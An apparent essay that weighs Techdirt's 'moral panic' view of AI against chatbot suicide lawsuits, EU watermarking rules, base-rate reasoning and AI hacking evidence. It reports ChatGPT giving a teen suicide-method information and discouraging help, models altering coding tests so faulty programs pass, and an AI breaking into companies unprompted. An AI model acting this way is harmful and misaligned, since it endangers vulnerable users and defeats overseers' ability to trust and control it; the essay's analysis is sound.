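The case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, is harder to reconcile with Techdirt's argument. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Techdirt (2025), a post that also appears to be Masnick's, covered the suit frankly. ChatGPT at first answered Raine with empathy and repeatedly urged him to tell someone how he felt. Later it gave him information about suicide methods, and at key moments it discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI has said in court that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. The parents' complaint says that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that is right, a court does not need to explain what causes suicide before asking why the conversations continued.

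Masnick also objects to liability because he thinks that blaming third parties denies the agency of the person who died and might even encourage someone who wants revenge. He cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a court refused to hold a publisher liable when readers of its mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms. But that publisher printed the same pages for everyone and knew nothing about the readers. Truthdig's opinion piece *Where’s a Moral Panic When You Need One?* points out this difference while making fun of the old scare about hidden messages in rock records. Unlike a record, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot composes its answer for one person, who may just have described a crisis.

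Masnick's prediction that lawsuits would lead to surveillance is stronger, although his first example doesn't quite fit. After the Raine suit, OpenAI announced that staff would review conversations in which users planned to hurt others, and might report those users to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

The law professor Jess Miers (2026) wrote *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* as a guest post for Techdirt after the comedian John Oliver devoted an episode of his show to the dangers of chatbots. Miers argues that people tell machines things they would never tell another person, partly because they fear judgment or a call to the police. If the law punishes companies whenever a conversation ends badly, they may stop their chatbots from discussing suicide, or have them just repeat a crisis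 line number, which some people in distress find cold. In reply to a reader, she apparently added that a weak claim can still force a small company to settle if it survives the first attempt to dismiss it. Miers and Yeh also warn in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that liability could leave users worse off.

Miers cites a study in which one in eight young people had used chatbots for mental health support, and over 90% of them said it helped. This is some evidence of a benefit, but people may call a chatbot helpful because it agreed with them, and a survey can't include anyone who died. She also accepts that earlier models often missed warning signs. In her Techdirt post, she writes that we can reasonably expect chatbots to avoid interactions that encourage suicide or provide methods. The Raines accuse OpenAI of failing to meet a very similar standard of care.

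Nobody knows whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large and troubled, some people would die by suicide even if the chatbot did them no harm, so the number of lawsuits can't measure its effect. This supports Masnick's objection to headlines about chatbots that kill. But the estimate also shows that OpenAI knows roughly how many vulnerable people rely on its product, which makes carelessness harder to excuse.

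The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that by December 2026 OpenAI was facing 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco. The Raines filed theirs in the same court. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families there who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of their accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. Masnick is right, then, that the blame has moved from social media to AI, but it may have moved because both products cause harm.

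### Labels for AI text

In August 2026 Masnick wrote about a law that he thinks grew out of an exaggerated fear. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The rule took effect on 2 August for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

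Whoever publishes the material has a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, places or events, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty to disclose text disappears if a human has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Stan (2026) observed in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that an article written entirely by AI can therefore appear without a label, while Anthropic's hidden mark also covers text that its model Claude only proofread.

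For images, companies can attach a signed record of where a file came from. The research centre CREATe points out that this doesn't work for text, because the record is lost when someone pastes the words into an email. The mark has to be in the choice of words instead. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or piece of a word, from several plausible candidates. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, describes a simple scheme in which a secret key divides the candidates into two groups at each step and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count the favoured words.

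If the groups are equal in size, an ordinary 200-word text will contain about 100 favoured words. The odds of the software finding 130 by chance are below 1 in 50,000. In a 20-word text, the same proportion, 13 favoured words, would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Short texts therefore provide little evidence, and heavy editing can remove the mark. Anthropic uses a more elaborate method, similar to Google's SynthID.

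In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Masnick argues that the EU law is aimed at "a threat that never really materialized", because people have correctly identified most AI fakes. He thinks the bigger problem is people who are caught on real video and claim that it is fake. He adds that many people are hostile to any use of AI, and that a watermark gives them a way to accuse others. The watermark doesn't show whether someone had Claude write an essay or tidy up their grammar. He expects non-native English speakers and some disabled people to suffer most.

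He blames Anthropic for part of this. The EU's code of practice doesn't require a mark on text that a model only translated or spellchecked, but Anthropic marks such text anyway, worldwide. He accepts that it would be difficult to separate this text from text the model generated. He doesn't believe the company's explanation that it has no "durable" way to limit the mark to Europe, since websites restrict features by country all the time.

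Masnick is mostly right about deepfakes in politics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. But Masnick is wrong if he means deepfakes in general. In 2024 criminals used a faked video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into transferring about $25 million, and in January 2026 users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real women and children on an enormous scale. Hidden marks would have done little about either, because an employee doesn't run a detector during a call with his boss, and a sexual image humiliates its subject even when everyone knows it is fake. Masnick would have had a better argument if he had used these cases to show that the rule misses much of the harm deepfakes do.

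The case for marking text doesn't depend on deepfakes, though. Editors could use the marks to spot mass-produced articles, and teachers could use them to find the essays that the Reading markers missed. The marks could also protect some of the people Masnick worries about. Teachers already use detectors that judge text by its style, and these make serious mistakes. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), tested seven of them on essays that people had written for an English exam, and on average the detectors attributed 61% of the essays to AI. A watermark detector rarely flags text written without AI, provided the text is long enough and the threshold is strict. Masnick's objection still holds for people who used AI reasonably, but a clearer social rule about what counts as reasonable might help them more than secrecy would. Monash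 Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* supports the marks but also notes a risk in them and calls for a shared understanding.

Six days later, Masnick added a privacy concern in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026). It comes from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency rules. In its example, a filmmaker sends a clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but her editing software has attached her name to the file by default. This danger comes from the signed records used for images and video, not from text watermarks, and better default settings would remove much of it. But a government could still require names in the records, as WITNESS warns.

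Some of Masnick's fears and most of the law's benefits depend on the public being able to check text for marks. Anthropic said it planned to offer a detector, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). But when the deadline for older systems arrived in December, Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) reported that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written something. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who designed a text watermark while at OpenAI, told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. The accusers Masnick worries about mostly still lack a detector, as do the teachers and editors it might help.

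## What a history of false alarms can and cannot show

Exam results and court records can test much of what Techdirt says about cheating and chatbots. Nothing comparable can test a prediction of human extinction, so it is tempting to judge that prediction by how earlier ones turned out. Written out, the panic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most past alarms over new technologies were unfounded.
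2. The alarm over AI is an alarm of the same kind.
3. So the alarm over AI is probably unfounded.

It can be reasonable to infer the next case from past ones. Someone who knows that most July days in Phoenix are dry can reasonably expect the next one to be dry, as long as it is an ordinary July day and nobody has seen a storm on the radar. The argument's problems are in what its conclusion means and what supports it.

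### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 new technologies have appeared and that 10% of them did the harm people feared. Suppose also that alarm greeted 90% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented. Nobody has the real ones.)

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

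Of the 810 alarms, 720 were false, and Masnick could write an accurate post about each of them. The other 90, or about 11%, were about technologies that turned out to be harmful. Learning that a technology caused alarm therefore raises the probability that it is harmful from 10% to about 11%, which hardly matters.

In this example, alarm over a new technology is probably unfounded, as the argument concludes, but only because 90% of technologies were harmless to begin with. Frequent panics show that alarm is weak evidence of danger, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks that so many people must have good reason to worry. But the panics don't make danger any less likely than the base rate, the 10% of technologies that caused harm.

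Alarm would lower the probability of harm only if it were more common over harmless technologies than over harmful ones. If people were alarmed by only 50% of the harmful ones and still by 80% of the harmless ones, alarm would lower the probability from 10% to 6.5%. This is conceivable. Parents notice what their children are reading, but hardly anyone worried about the refrigerant Freon until 1974, when two chemists worked out that such gases could destroy the ozone layer. But Masnick has not argued this, and he would need a list of dangerous technologies as well as harmless ones to do so.

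If a precaution is certain to prevent a harm that has an 11% chance of happening, it is worth taking when the harm would be more than nine times as bad as the precaution. A ban on comic books probably fails that test, but a smoke alarm easily passes it, even though burnt toast sets it off far more often than fire does.

This reasoning becomes unreliable at the extreme. Extinction would be so bad that multiplying its harm by almost any probability, however poorly supported, seems to justify almost any precaution, including ones that delay new medicines or leave AI to a few large firms, as Masnick fears. The probability therefore needs better support than a guess, and past panics can't provide it because, although no technology has ever wiped out humanity, nobody would be alive to record it if one had.

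### The alarms that aren't on the list

The real base rate could be far from 10%. Masnick collects alarms that look foolish now, and such a collection can't show how many alarms proved right. It would leave out the alarm over leaded petrol, for example. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, several places banned the fuel, and public health experts warned against putting lead into the air of every street. A federal committee found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed in 1926, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. British factory inspectors reported the danger of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't finish banning asbestos until 1999.

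Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) cites leaded petrol and Freon against *Pessimists Archive*, a podcast that collects old fears of telephones, bicycles and novels much as Masnick does. The essay goes too far in calling the record of past technologies "simply irrelevant" to new ones that raise new problems. It also argues that most new things are bad, but its evidence is mostly startups and consumer products that failed to sell, which doesn't show that they did harm.

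It is also unclear whether many of the old fears were false alarms. In *The doomers were right*, the pseudonymous blogger algon33 points out that coffee houses did breed revolutionaries and that machines did put textile workers out of work, though the blogger still thinks both innovations were worth it. The Luddites, who smashed those machines, were right about their own trade but wrong if they thought the country would end up poorer, so their fears can be counted as either a false alarm or a correct prediction.

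Other fears look false because people did something about them. Grady and Castro made a case much like Masnick's in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published in May 2023 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually argues against new rules for technology. Even they concede that a fear that never came true may have concerned a real risk, because society and markets often adapted. For example, American musicians who feared that records would ruin them stopped recording in 1942 and won royalties as a result. The concession is awkward for their advice to hold off on laws aimed at generative AI until the panic is over, since past societies didn't always wait to act.

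Some of the famous panics may hardly have happened. Writing for *The New York Times* in March 2026, Andrew Heisel looked for evidence of a telephone panic in *Americans Didn't Panic About the Telephone*. He reviewed more than 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that mentioned the telephone in its first 30 years, and found no evidence of panic. Yet lists of panics routinely include the telephone. Cashmore, for example, dates a telephone panic from the 1880s to the 1920s in *Mediaphobia* and describes women's use of the phone as a supposed moral danger.

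Heisel's search doesn't refute Masnick's telephone example, which is about a century old and falls after those 30 years. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) also offers a little evidence that the telephone caused alarm, quoting a 1935 writer who listed it among the inventions that had alarmed parents. But scattered complaints don't amount to a panic, and a historian can find complaints about nearly anything.

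If only 40% of the harmless technologies in the example had caused alarm, alarm would have raised the probability of harm from 10% to 20%. People should therefore take a real panic more seriously if many of Masnick's examples turn out to be only a few funny quotations.

### Which past cases to compare

Statisticians call the set of past cases used for comparison a reference class, and the choice of class can decide the answer. Most of Masnick's examples are media and amusements. The people who feared these would corrupt the young neither made them nor liked them. Grady and Castro likewise compare generative AI with printed books, recorded sound and film, because all of them made content much cheaper to produce or distribute.

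That is a sensible class for the fear that AI will ruin art or students' prose, but a poor one for the fear that an AI system will break into computers or escape its developers' control. The second fear is about technical failure, and some of the people building the technology share it. A closer comparison is with engineers' and scientists' warnings about their own work, which have a mixed record.

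In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters argued against launching *Challenger* because cold weather could stiffen the rubber seals. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. In 1974, by contrast, leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause some gene-splicing experiments that they feared might create new diseases. The work resumed under safety rules, and the diseases never appeared, even after regulators relaxed the rules a great deal. This suggests that the rules weren't what prevented them, so Masnick could fairly cite this case in support of his argument.

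The physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire. They went ahead after calculating that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. They relied on that calculation, not on the fact that people had once been afraid of trains. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, so both sides rely on analogies more than they should.

Grady and Castro answer this kind of objection under the heading "This Time Is Not Different", with a good example. Tristan Harris once said that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, but newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane. People who claim that their fear is new often haven't checked. But Harris's mistake about bicycles has no bearing on whether AI can write software that attacks a hospital.

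### Masnick's best reply

Masnick could drop the claim that history makes AI look safe and keep a weaker one that is much harder to rebut. The weaker claim is that people get alarmed about new technology whether or not it is dangerous, so their alarm is almost no evidence of danger, and anyone who wants a law should bring evidence about the technology itself. He already argues roughly this way in his better posts.

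Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies how digital technology affects young people, suggests why alarm might be so indiscriminate. Her paper opens with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Preston compared the children's listening to an alcoholic's drinking, and researchers now make similar comparisons about social media.

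Orben divides the cycle into four stages. First, a technology spreads quickly, especially among children, and people link it to something that already troubles them, such as youth violence or poor mental health. Politicians then take up the worry, often to their own advantage, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat each technology as unrelated to the last. By the time they have results, a newer technology has arrived and people are worrying about that instead.

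Everything in the first stage can happen whether the technology is harmful or harmless. If Orben is right, alarm should be nearly as common for harmless technologies as for harmful ones, as in the invented figures of 90% and 80%. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* offers some psychological evidence that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, which fits Geigner's suggestion that panics last about a generation. The study also warns that this finding should not necessarily calm fears about any particular new technology.

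Orben draws a different lesson than Masnick does. She complains that slow research delays the policies needed to make technology benefit society. According to Future, a site run by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, she proposes working out what people will panic about in five or ten years and starting to collect data now. Someone who followed that advice for AI would want more and earlier testing.

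Her account also fits some fears of AI much better than others. In the panics she describes, critics worry about children, immigrants or women and seldom think they are at risk themselves. AI researchers who predict human extinction expect to die along with everyone else, so the psychology of worried parents doesn't explain their fears very well. They may still be wrong, and people who have worked together for years may share the same mistakes.

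### Has the fear faded?

Moral panics are supposed to be volatile, and Grady and Castro based a forecast on this. Their "tech panic cycle" runs from Trusting Beginnings through Rising Panic and Deflating Fears to Moving On. In 2023 they placed generative AI at Rising Panic, with fear not yet at its height. They expected the fear to decline as the public got to know the technology, but didn't say when.

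More than three years later, the decline has not happened in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021. That share rose to 52% in 2023, stayed at 50% or higher, and was 52% again in June 2026. It fell by only one point in 2024, which gives little support to Weiss-Blatt's claim that AI panic collapsed that year, though she may have been thinking more of politics and the press.

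Another survey series fit the forecast better until recently. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI had improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share is nearly half. Young adults use chatbots more than older adults do, so familiarity does not seem to be reducing their concern.

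Wording can change such results considerably, so Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative views than positive ones. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported another poll, in which 64% said that AI was developing too fast. These views need not be panic in the everyday sense, since someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still use a chatbot for everyday tasks.

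Opinion abroad is different. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This somewhat supports Masnick's argument. People in most of these countries can use much the same models, so the differences in fear probably come largely from something other than the models, perhaps worries about jobs or distrust of the companies. American politics also seems to matter. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

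Worry that stays level for three years is not very volatile, so by Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria it looks less like a moral panic than it did in 2023. On Geigner's view that panics last a generation, it could continue into the 2040s and still count as one. No poll could count against a theory that combines both views. If the fear fades, that won't show it was mistaken, since hardly anyone panics about cars, yet they still kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

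### How large is the threat?

Judging whether a fear is disproportionate requires some measure of the threat. Reason's *Panic Attacks* discusses this problem in the case of terrorism. Some people say fear of terrorism can't be a moral panic because the danger is real. The historian Philip Jenkins also saw no classic panic, but because he saw no disproportionate fear. His test is better, since people can exaggerate a real danger too. By that test, people can't justify every fear of AI by citing a few examples of harm, or dismiss them all by citing a few silly predictions.

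There is now fairly good evidence for the fear that AI could be used for hacking. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* recounts Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic was describing its own product, but the OpenBSD flaw was real and needed a patch.

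Finding flaws in software is only part of a break-in. A company with an alert security team would still be hard to get into, though many organisations don't have one.

Tests in which someone asks a model to carry out an attack also don't show what it would do unasked. The July break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs are more relevant, because nobody had told the system to attack either company. On a smaller scale, researchers have repeatedly caught models cheating on coding tests, for example by changing the test so that a faulty program passes.

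None of this shows that AI is likely to cause extinction. Breaking into a company to get a better test score is not an attempt to gain power, and finding a flaw in a web browser falls far short of controlling several countries' armed forces. To cause extinction, a model would also need harmful goals that survived its training, a way to hide them, and abilities far beyond hacking. The evidence makes the early steps of the argument more believable, since models can now find serious weaknesses and don't reliably stay within their limits, but the later steps remain about as uncertain as before.

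Fear of AI hacking therefore no longer looks out of proportion. Fear of extinction might be, but nobody has a measurement that would show it. Masnick can say that the people who predict extinction haven't proved their case, but to call their fear a moral panic in the sociologists' sense, he would have to prove that it is out of proportion.

### Techdirt on Mythos

When Techdirt's writers had specific evidence of a danger, they more or less dropped the panic argument. They had such evidence in the case of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic had given more than 40 technology companies early access to it so that they could repair their software.

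The April post on Techdirt, apparently by regular contributor Cathy Gellis, took all this seriously and didn't compare it to past panics over the printing press or the waltz. It called the risk to the nation's cybersecurity "greater than we have ever before contended with". Large companies could probably cope, but Gellis worried about hospitals, town governments and local dentists, who run old software and can't afford to secure it. She also worried that the next company to build such a model might have fewer scruples.

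A reader complained that this was the kind of AI doomerism Techdirt had warned against. Apparently it was Gellis who replied that she didn't think the site had ever said AI had no downsides. Other readers called the announcement theatre and suspected Anthropic of exaggerating to impress investors. One answered that if Mythos couldn't do what Anthropic said, the large companies testing it would soon find out. Testing is a better way to judge the warning than asking whether it sounds like earlier ones.

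Masnick was more guarded, writing on Techdirt on 15 June that Anthropic's talk about Mythos could be the greatest marketing hype ever or an appropriate level of caution, but was "more likely: somewhere in between". People in the industry had told him that the tool was good and useful but "not magical". He relied on their knowledge of the technology and didn't bring up the history of panics to settle the question.

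His real target in that post was the Trump administration. It had just imposed export controls that made Anthropic shut off two newer models, after Amazon researchers found a way around their safeguards. Masnick objected that the government had acted with "zero due process". Anthropic said that the researchers had used the workaround to find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, the shutdown was a poor response even if the danger was real, and Masnick could oppose it without calling the danger imaginary.
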